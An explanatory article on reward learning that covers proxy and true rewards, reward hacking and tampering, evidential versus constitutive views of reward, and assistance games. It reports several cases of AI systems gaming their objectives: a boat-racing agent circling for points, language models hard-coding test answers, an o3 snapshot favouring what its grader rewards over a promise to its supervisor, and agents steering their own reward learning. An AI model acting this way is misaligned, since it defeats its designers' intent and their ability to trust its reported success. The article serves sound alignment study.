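# Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the reward signal in reward learning

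## What are a proxy reward and an intended goal, and what can be uncertain about them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they usually reward something they can measure instead, such as a game score or a sensor reading. Reward learning is the study of how a system can infer from such measurements which reward it should pursue. The system can be uncertain about what its designers want, and about how far the reward it receives indicates or produces what they want.

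### A robot with a dust sensor

For example, the owner of a household robot might want a usable room, meaning a clean floor, a clear path to the desk and chairs that people can sit on. The owner has no formula for usability, so they fit the robot with a dust sensor that points at the floor. The less dust the sensor detects, the more reward the robot receives.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard vocabulary for such a case. The robot is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives some description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, and the environment is in a new state. Here the state covers the dust on the floor, the position of the furniture and the condition of the sensor, and the actions include vacuuming, moving a chair,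 picking up a sock and waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives. In most textbook problems the two agree, but they differ if a sock lands on the robot's dust sensor. The owner's rule still assigns a low number to a dusty floor, while the sensor sends a high one. Sutton and Barto treat sensors and the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when the hardware is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. That is a modeling convention, and it may not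 hold for a physical machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that reward is always computed somewhere physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with enough reach could in principle tamper with it.

### The true reward and its stand-in

The true reward is the intended goal written as a reward function. It gives each state of the room a number for how usable the owner would find it. The robot never sees this function. It has a proxy reward, "less dust, more reward", which stands in for the true one. Sutton and Barto warn in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". In their example, a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

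Some differences between the proxy and true reward are harmless. If the owner doubles every payment, the robot's best behaviour stays the same. Reward misspecification is a difference that changes which behaviour counts as best. For instance, the quickest way to get a dust-free floor may be to heap the chairs, books and laundry onto the bed and vacuum the bare boards. This earns a top score under the dust rule but leaves the room unusable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more widely, to cover any case where the proxy fails to preserve the true reward's ordering from better to worse. This can happen even if both functions agree about the best behaviour.

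Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In its example, a robot has three rooms to clean, and the true reward is one point per room. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no two cleaning plans are ranked in opposite orders, so the pair is not hackable. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because the two omitted rooms together are worth more than the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores one on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores zero on the proxy and two on the true reward. The paper also counts reward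 tampering, which means altering the process that produces the reward signal, as a special case of reward hacking.

The best-known real case is a boat race, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a game whose aim, as most people understand it, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to catch them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent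 more than human players. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that it did so "while losing every race". DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, but in this game the extra reward changed which policy was best.

In the boat race, the game added up the points correctly, so the signal matched the proxy reward function exactly. The only fault was that the points did not match the goal. With a sock on the dust sensor there is a further fault, because the number that arrives differs from the one the owner's rule would give. Both faults produce a high number where the true reward is low, and Everitt and colleagues cover both with one formal model of false reward signals. They also mention that the true reward in the boat race could be the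 boat's final position or its finishing time, depending on what the designers intended, so someone who knew that the score was a poor guide would still have had to ask what the goal was.

### Where the probability goes

The owner's goal leads them to choose a sensor, and the sensor's readings are the reward signal. An observation model gives the probability of each thing the robot might observe (a proxy, a reading, a human choice) for each possible true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function that a designer writes down as an observation about the intended one. They assume that the better the behaviour a proxy produces in the situations the designer had in mind, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy.

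Let θ be the true reward, x the observed proxy or signal, and m an account of how θ leads to x. The observation model is then P(x | θ, m). Goal uncertainty is probability spread over different candidates for θ, and reliability uncertainty is probability spread over different candidates for m.

A small calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the robot works with two candidates for θ. Either the owner cares only about a dust-free floor, or the owner wants a usable room. Before any evidence, the floor has probability 0.4 and the usable room 0.6. The robot then registers that the owner has chosen a dust sensor, when a camera that checks for clear paths was also on sale. According to the observation model, an owner who cares only about the floor would choose the dust sensor with probability 0.9, and an owner who wants a usable room would choose it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule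 multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(floor | dust sensor) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

The updated probabilities are the posterior. The floor has risen from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the usable room has fallen to about 0.33.

The remaining one-third probability can change what the robot does. Suppose heaping the furniture on the bed is worth 10 if only the floor counts and −8 if the owner wants a usable room, while vacuuming around the furniture is worth 7 in either case. A robot that treats the more likely candidate as certain will heap the furniture, since 10 is more than 7. A robot that uses the whole posterior will vacuum around the furniture, since heaping has an expected value of only 4 (2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 8).

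The calculation assumed the figures 0.9 and 0.3 for how this owner picks sensors, but they may be wrong. An owner who buys whatever is cheapest would choose the dust sensor equally often under either goal, so the choice would leave the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. A robot with reliability uncertainty assigns probabilities to possibilities like these, including whether the owner is careful or careless and whether the sensor is working or covered by a sock. Many models reduce the human part of the link to one number, the rationality parameter β, which measures how closely a person's choices or reward design follow what the person wants. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, β = 0 makes every proxy equally likely whatever the designer's goal, while a very large β makes the designer almost certain to write one of the proxies that serve the goal best.

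### Reliable as evidence and reliable as an instrument

"The sensor is reliable" can mean two things. The sensor can be reliable as evidence, meaning that a high reward reading indicates that the room is usable, or as an instrument, meaning that a robot that drives the reading as high as possible thereby makes the room usable.

Suppose the owner keeps a record of 100 ordinary days on which people do the cleaning. On 50 of them the reading is high, and the room is usable on 45 of those. On the other 50 the reading is low, and the room is usable on 10. Over the whole period the room is usable 55 percent of the time, and on days with a high reading 90 percent. The sensor is good evidence, because people who vacuum a floor generally tidy up as well. The owner now trains the robot to maximise the reading, and the robot has three policies within reach:

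| Policy | Days with a high reading | Days with a usable room |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room and vacuum | 90% | 85% |
| Heap everything on the bed and vacuum | 97% | 5% |
| Cover the sensor and do nothing else | 100% | 20% |

Training favours covering the sensor, and the room is usable one day in five. The owner's record was accurate, but it came from days when nobody was trying to raise the reading. Once the robot covers the sensor, the reading is high every day whatever the state of the room, so a high reading is no longer evidence that the room is usable. The probability stays at 20 percent, the same as before anyone checked the reading.

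*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this contrast. The definition starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If a high reading and a usable room each count as 1 and their opposites as 0, the correlation in the owner's record is about 0.70, and training lowers the average true reward from 0.55 to 0.20. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies for the goal. For example, optimising the exact negative of the true reward gives a bad result but doesn't count as reward hacking.

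Much of the gap between the proxy and the goal exists because the proxy has little effect on the goal. Housekeeping produces both low dust and a usable room, but low dust alone does little to make the room usable. Amodei and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to how much bleach it uses. Bleach use is then good evidence of cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may simply pour it down the drain.

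When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, a breakdown commonly called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. Covering the sensor is what the paper calls metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves the goal untouched, as a teacher does by changing grades. Heaping the furniture on the bed is closer to the paper's extremal case, where pressure on the measure pushes the world into a region in which the old relationship no longer holds. Presumably the owner's record included no day with both a spotless floor and a buried bed. The paper also describes an effect that can occur without any odd behaviour. If a reading equals the true value plus random error, the highest readings are partly due to lucky errors, so the true values on those days will tend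 to be lower than the readings.

Developers of language models face the same gap. They train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to score a language model's outputs, and they commonly check it against judgements it has not seen. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why this check cannot show that the reward model will be reliable during optimisation: optimisation shifts the outputs towards kinds that were rare or absent in the original data, and the reward model has to stay accurate there. The problem also arises in robotics, where a reward model's overall accuracy does not show whether a robot trained on it has learned to act on the wrong object, according to the October 2026 paper *CriticHack*.

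Reliability uncertainty therefore has two parts. The robot can be unsure whether a high reading indicates a usable room, and whether raising the reading would make the room usable. It could also treat the reading only as evidence, not as something to maximise. According to *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), reward signals work this way in natural minds.

A system's reward may not match what its designers want. Should the system be uncertain about the goal, or about how the reward relates to the goal? When does that choice change what the system does?

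## Is a reward the goal itself or evidence about the goal?

Suppose the dust sensor sends the household robot a reading of 8. On the constitutive view of reward, the robot has received 8 units of what it maximises, and its only remaining task is to get more. On the evidential view, the robot has received information, which may be wrong, about something else that it maximises, such as how usable the room is.

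Textbooks generally assume that the reward is the goal itself. The best-known form of this view is the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be treated as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

### Two jobs for one number

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, presented the most developed case for the evidential reading in a May 2026 talk about people and animals. It seems that whatever serves as reward in a brain must both supply simple, innate signals that update what the creature has learned and be what the creature is ultimately trying to get.

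One candidate for the reward in human learning is the innate response to things like rich food, sex and injury. Such signals are simple enough to drive learning. But if they were also the target, people would pursue science or love only to get more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. The other candidate is the satisfaction of goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. People plausibly want these things for their own sake, but they have to learn to want them, and that learning already needs a target.

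De Font-Reaulx proposes that the target is a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the brain updates its estimates of this quantity using reward signals as evidence. He compares this with seeing depth. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the object is. In the same way, eating a doughnut produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate how good doughnuts are. Someone who knows they are looking at an optical illusion can discount what they see. Likewise, someone who reads that the doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without taking another bite.

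Basic value need not be a real feature of the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy, because the explanation needs only the quantity that Kurt's mind estimates and acts on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) had already proposed something similar in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They hold that people can have beliefs about their own values, much as they have beliefs about a fictional character, and that they learn about those values from reward signals, as viewers learn about the character from a screen. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx generalises the idea, claiming that a rational agent doesn't determine how valuable an option is, just as it doesn't determine how much the option weighs.

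The doughnut example doesn't show which reading is right, because both sides expect the person to want the doughnut less. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the label predicts weight gain or a stomach ache, and so less reward later.

### Learning about a hidden target

Temporal-difference learning is a standard way for an agent to estimate how much reward each state leads to. The agent keeps a number V(s) for every state s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r, it changes that number:

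δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The error δ is the reward the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and the step size α sets how far one error moves the estimate. De Font-Reaulx's example is a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese worth 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1. With α at 0.5, the estimated value of the sound rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 the next time, and so on towards 1, at which point the mouse fully expects the cheese.

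In this rule, r is both what the agent estimates and what corrects its estimates. De Font-Reaulx separates the two with a modified decision process. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The agent never sees this value, only an observation o whose probability depends on θ and on what has just happened. With enough computing power, the agent could hold a probability for each candidate θ, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and estimate value by averaging over the candidates. The ordinary decision process is the special case in which the observation is the value itself.

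A simpler agent can just put o into the temporal-difference rule in place of r. De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this to work, which is that the signal is unbiased for one-step basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true parameter. The condition means that if the agent made the same move many times, its signals would average out to the move's true basic value, though individual signals could be badly off. The average error δ is therefore the same as if the agent had received the basic value directly, and the noise cancels out if the step size shrinks in the right way. The estimates then converge on the true long-run values if the agent stores a separate number for each state and keeps visiting all of them.

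In de Font-Reaulx's failure case, the hidden goal is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Suppose a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 5 and a doughnut has a basic value of 1, while the sugar signal averages 1 for the lentils and 6 for the doughnut. If nothing follows the meal, V(s′) is zero and the estimates settle at 1 and 6. The agent picks the doughnut, and more meals will not correct the choice. The sugar signal does harm because its error depends on the food. A signal that read 2 too high for both foods would do no harm, because the lentils would still rank first.

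A Bayesian agent could avoid the mistake if it considered that the signal might track sugar and had other evidence, such as the label. The unbiasedness condition removes this reliability uncertainty by assuming in advance how the signal relates to the goal. Even a correct model is not always enough. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a case in which two hypotheses about an unseen reward lead to the same observations, so the agent can never find out which is true, even though none of its actions are irreversible.

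The sugar case also shows that the two readings may differ little in practice. Suppose one agent wants sugar for its own sake and another treats sugar as evidence of healthy eating. If both learn by the temporal-difference rule alone, they store the same value estimates and order the same doughnut. Their choices can differ only if the second agent can act on a reason to distrust the signal.

### Whatever fills the slot

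When de Font-Reaulx raised the distinction in the comments on *Reward Function Design* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes doubted that it was useful. He replied that a reward function is whatever fills the reward-function slot in a particular algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to it is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. In a finite world that the agent has fully explored, he said, most algorithms will eventually produce an agent that maximises the reward. In other settings, the agent may care about the reward, ignore it or not know it exists. Byrnes asked for an example of an algorithm with each kind of reward.

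De Font-Reaulx gave temporal-difference learning as the constitutive example. He knew of no well-known algorithm that was purely evidential, but he described one in which the agent maximises a hidden quantity θ and observes r = θ + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero. Suppose this agent expects θ to be 4, trusts that guess as much as a single reading, and then reads 10. It will revise its estimate of θ to 7, whereas an agent that maximises r itself has received a reward of 10.

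This answers the request, since the two agents would run different code. But in his talk, de Font-Reaulx uses the temporal-difference rule for an evidential agent too, so the same rule is an example of both readings. We cannot tell from the rule alone which reading is right for a given system. We also have to know what else the system represents, especially whether it has any model of how its signal could go wrong.

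Byrnes also has a different explanation for behaviour that seems to favour the evidential reading. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. De Font-Reaulx can say that they regard the drug's reward as misleading evidence. Byrnes distinguishes the reward function from the learned value function that people consult when they plan. The reward function would score the drug highly, but someone who has never taken it has not received that reward, and their value function, shaped by the rest of their life, scores the drug as bad. Both accounts predict that people will refuse the first dose, but they seem to differ about later doses. If people could fully discount a signal that they knew to be artificial, someone who understood the drug could take it and want it no more than before. Addiction suggests that people can discount such a signal only in part,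 if at all.

### Reward as something that shapes the agent

Both readings assume that an agent is trying to maximise something, either the reward or a quantity behind it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the usual version of this assumption for trained neural networks. He argues that such agents will not, in general, come to value their reward above all else, and that reward is better understood as a means of changing the agent than as a statement of how good an outcome is.

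A later note to the essay limits it to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly. In the simplest of them, the update after an action is:

change in weights = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s, the gradient ∇ is the direction to shift the weights to raise that probability, and G is the return that followed. A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return only scales the update, so the network does not have to receive it as an input or predict it.

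Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. When the reward comes, the robot's network has been recognising and moving trash, so the update strengthens those routines. The robot may later work out that the button triggers the updates. Knowing this gives it no obvious reason to press the button itself, and it may have a reason not to, since pressing would train it to press buttons instead of picking up trash.

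Turner answers the objection that training favours whichever agent collects the most reward by arguing that it equally favours anything that goes along with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also favours agents that go to red objects. Something similar happened in a well-known experiment, where researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably end up with a policy that maximises reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything, including any drug on the other side of the world, and he expects no real agent to explore like that.

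De Font-Reaulx partly agrees. He distinguishes target states, which are states of the world an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which are the quantities it uses to represent how valuable a state is. Eating an ice cream can be a target state, and the value conveyed by the brain's reward signal is a success metric. Terminal and instrumental goals are both target states in this scheme. He accepts that agents seldom learn to pursue reward as a target state, but he thinks an agent that keeps learning still needs a success metric, because it has to weigh its present goals against exploring for something better and needs a common measure to do so. The argument is weaker for a model that has stopped learning, since its target states are then fixed and it may never use the metric again.

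Language models have since raised more doubts about Turner's view because they often engage in reward hacking, for example by hard-coding the answers that software tests expect. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that a model can take such shortcuts without caring about the reward number. But he withdraws an argument he made in 2022, that a motive to seek reward would have to take hold early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

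In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The documents for the first copy implied that the automated grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, wants the opposite style. The documents for the second copy swapped these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second does. If the first copy uses it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

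The team applied the test to successive snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. Whether a late snapshot kept a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In another test, a late snapshot was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

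So, at least in this run, reinforcement learning made a model care what its grader wants. That makes it harder to argue that reward only shapes an agent during training and is not something the finished agent cares about. It does not refute Turner's narrower claim that agents will not value reward above all else, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader to achieve some other aim.

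### When the best reward differs from the goal

If designers use reward to shape an agent, the reward that does this best may not look much like their goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. They start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole lifetime and plays the part of the designer's goal. For an agent A, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when A learns from it:

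r*_A = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of A's lifetime with reward r, in an environment drawn at random from some range. The definition does not require r to resemble F, and the r it selects depends on A as well as on the goal.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The researchers searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action the bird had not recently taken from the same place.

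| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the goal | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird did far worse when it was rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted than when it wandered at random. It can't see a worm until it is standing on it, and it plans as if its current view contained all the information about the world. It therefore expects food where it has found food before, and it gets stuck. The novelty reward keeps it moving from corridor to corridor, and the small reward for eating makes it stop for worms.

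In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food during the first half of its life. The best reward gave a smaller penalty for being hungry while opening a box than for being hungry otherwise. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and when food appeared, it had already learned how to get it.

Eating a worm is an exact measure of the bird's fitness, so a reward for eating meets de Font-Reaulx's unbiasedness condition, but the bird given this reward still ate about one worm per lifetime. This does not contradict his convergence result, which assumes an agent that can tell its states apart, and the bird cannot. But an accurate signal is not enough to make a limited agent behave well, and a less accurate one may work much better.

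Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how this depends on the agent's limits. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From some places, the bird had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. When it could plan only fewer steps, it generally did better with a reward of its own than with the designer's. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, no other reward beat the designer's goal. The researchers conjecture that an agent without any such limits would never benefit from a different reward.

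A good proxy therefore doesn't have to resemble the goal, but it may be good only for the agent it was designed for. A bird that toured the corridors forever and never ate would keep collecting the novelty reward, so that reward is hackable in the sense defined by Skalse and colleagues. The bird in the experiment didn't exploit this, but a better planner might. In the box experiment, some of the rewards tested made agents so eager to open boxes that they didn't stop to eat. A designer who upgrades the agent may have to change a reward that used to work.

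This also makes it harder to infer the goal from the reward. Someone who saw only the weights 0.147 and 0.989 would probably conclude that the designer mainly wanted the agent to travel the corridors and cared much less about worms. Inverse reward design, which treats the designer's written reward as evidence of the intended one, would have to allow for designers who chose the reward to suit a weak learner.

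### Facts, definitions and whose uncertainty

Some of these disputes are factual. Researchers can measure whether reinforcement learning makes a given model seek reward, as Højmark and colleagues did. Whether brains treat reward as evidence is harder to determine. De Font-Reaulx points to findings that dopamine activity encodes the error δ, but these findings fit both readings because the two can share the same update rule. A better test would be whether people stop letting a reward signal change what they want once they learn it is artificial.

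Other disagreements are about words. The "optimization target" of reinforcement learning can mean what the training algorithm searches for, which is a policy with high reward, or what the resulting policy tries to achieve. Turner's claim about trained agents uses the second meaning, so it is compatible with the textbook account of the algorithm. Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx could agree on every line of an agent's code and still disagree about whether to call its signal a reward or an observation.

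They also meant different things by "success". Byrnes meant that the AI is trying to do what its programmer wanted. De Font-Reaulx explained that he meant success from the agent's own point of view. His θ is whatever the agent maximises, whereas in the household robot example θ is what the owner wants. The two are the same only if someone builds the agent that way. A machine version of Kurt could be uncertain about what is holy and weigh its evidence carefully without ever considering what its designers wanted.

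A robot that learns by the plain temporal-difference rule stores one number for each state and no probabilities about its sensor, so it has no uncertainty of its own. Its owner may strongly suspect that the dust reading is a poor guide to whether a room is usable, but this doesn't affect the robot unless the owner changes the reward or builds the suspicion into the robot.

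## When does it matter where the uncertainty is placed?

An owner who distrusts the dust sensor can design the robot to be uncertain about its goal or about the sensor's reliability. If the robot makes a single choice by expected value, the two designs can lead to the same decision. A robot with no uncertainty can also make that decision if the owner gives it the right fixed reward.

### One choice, one average

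Let R_θ(a) be the value of act a when the true reward is θ. A robot with goal uncertainty averages over the candidates:

Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ(a) = R̄(a)

The result is one number per act, so R̄ is an ordinary reward function, the probability-weighted mean of the candidates. A robot certain of R̄ would rank every act in the same order as the uncertain robot. For example, a robot could have a fixed reward of 4 for heaping the furniture on the bed and 7 for vacuuming around it, and never consider that the owner might want anything else. It would still make the same choice as the earlier robot with two candidate goals.

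With reliability uncertainty, the robot has a joint posterior over the goal θ and the account m of how the goal leads to the signal x:

Σ_θ Σ_m P(θ, m | x) R_θ(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) R_θ(a)

The value of the act depends on θ and not on m, so m matters only through its effect on the probability of each goal. Suppose tidying the desk is worth +1 if the owner wants it tidy and −1 if they don't. One robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the owner wants a tidy desk. Another has received a message asking for a tidy desk, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the message is right and a 30 percent chance that it is the reverse of what the owner wants. Both robots value tidying at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

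Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the equivalence as a warning in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. Their method is meant to give a robot the right uncertainty about its reward, but they point out that a robot that maximises expected reward will ignore that uncertainty.

The equivalence also holds for long plans, as long as the robot learns nothing about the goal along the way. A policy's expected return is the reward for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy leads there, and those weights don't depend on the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this by extending a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the 2016 paper's example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches,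 and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The mean is 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The robot makes staples, just as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

### Making the goal a fact about the world

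Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a robot should not simply adopt the reward function it infers from a person's behaviour. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not start trying to get coffee for itself. They instead give the robot a fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what the human's reward is.

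To do this, they enlarge the state to a pair (s, θ), where s is the visible layout of the room and θ is what the owner wants. The reward R(s, a; θ) is a fixed and fully known function of that pair and the action. At the start, s and θ are drawn from a distribution P₀(s₀, θ). The owner sees θ but the robot doesn't, so the goal is a part of the state hidden from the robot. They prove that finding the best pair of policies for owner and robot reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A room with 1,000 possible layouts and two possible goals has 2,000 of them. The robot's best behaviour then depends only on the current layout and the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ.

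This model is called an assistance game, and researchers still use the enlarged state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from the same joint distribution over states and goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the idea to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies used around ten or fewer.

Whether such a robot is uncertain about its goal depends on how we describe the goal. It is certain that it should do what the owner wants, but uncertain which of two room layouts is better. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. We can call this agent unsure how much it values cake, or sure of a single utility function whose value depends on history. Either way, it has a reason to study the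 assassination.

The redescription also works in reverse. Suppose a robot is certain that its owner wants a usable room but doesn't know whether chairs by the window make it less usable. If we write the robot's reward as a function of where the chairs are, the robot is uncertain about its reward. Whether something counts as a goal or a fact therefore depends partly on what the designer holds fixed.

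The goal "do what they want" is also not completely fixed, because it could refer to what the owner would say now or to what they would say after living with the result for a week. A robot that is unsure which of these to serve is again uncertain about its goal, this time about what counts as "what they want". The designer can add another variable to the state to represent this uncertainty, but eventually they have to write down a function that the robot treats as fixed.

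Using the enlarged state also means assuming that θ is fixed before the robot acts. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the case where it isn't. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and being a banker gives a reward of 10 while being a doctor gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

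The researchers trained a simple agent on a grid version of this problem, in which both parents would say "doctor" and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Until it asked, the agent gave each career a probability of one half. It learned never to ask and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. It earned −0.1 as measured by the doctor's reward, when it could have earned 0.9. The agent was maximising its average reward correctly, but it treated the goal as something its questions would create. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment and not on the agent's actions. Learning the reward is then ordinary learning about facts.

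### Correlated mistakes

Suppose the robot can tidy the desk and the shelf. Each task is worth +1 if the owner wants it done and −1 if not. In one version, there is a 70 percent chance that the owner wants each task done, independently of the other. In the other version, a single message asks for both tasks. There is a 70 percent chance that the message is right about both and a 30 percent chance that it is reversed, so that the owner wants neither done.

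| What the owner wants | Independent wishes | One message for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both tidied | 49% | 70% |
| Only the desk tidied | 21% | 0% |
| Only the shelf tidied | 21% | 0% |
| Neither tidied | 9% | 30% |

Each act is worth 0.4 in both versions, so the robot tidies the desk first. The owner then says that they didn't want the desk tidied. If the wishes are independent, tidying the shelf is still worth 0.4, so the robot tidies it too. If both requests came from one message, that message must have been reversed, and tidying the shelf is now worth −1.

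The robot's responsiveness to correction depends only on the joint distribution, so uncertainty about reliability does not in itself make the robot more responsive. An owner who hates having their things moved would object to both acts. A prior over goals that gives such an owner a probability of 30 percent, and an owner who likes everything tidy 70 percent, produces the same right-hand column and the same behaviour. Conversely, two messages that can each be reversed independently would produce the left-hand column.

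In practice, where the uncertainty is placed still affects which joint distribution the designer writes down. A designer who lists the owner's possible wishes item by item can easily end up treating them as independent, but is likely to remember when modeling a sensor that one fault affects every reading.

An agent's goal can also be correlated with other facts about the world. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the coin lands, the agent can press a switch that swaps its goal but not its side. The probability that it will want white to win is one half whether or not it presses the switch, but it presses because it will then want its own side to lose, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

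### When the robot can still learn

The mean reward is a good substitute for the whole distribution only if the distribution will not change. Suppose the robot can ask about the desk before touching anything. Without asking, it would tidy both places, for an expected value of 0.8. If the wishes about the desk and the shelf are independent, the answer lets it leave the desk alone when tidying it is unwanted but gives no information about the shelf, so the expected value rises to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If both requests come from one message, the answer settles both, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Asking therefore adds 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A robot with a fixed reward of 0.4 for each act would gain nothing by asking, because no answer could change what it does.

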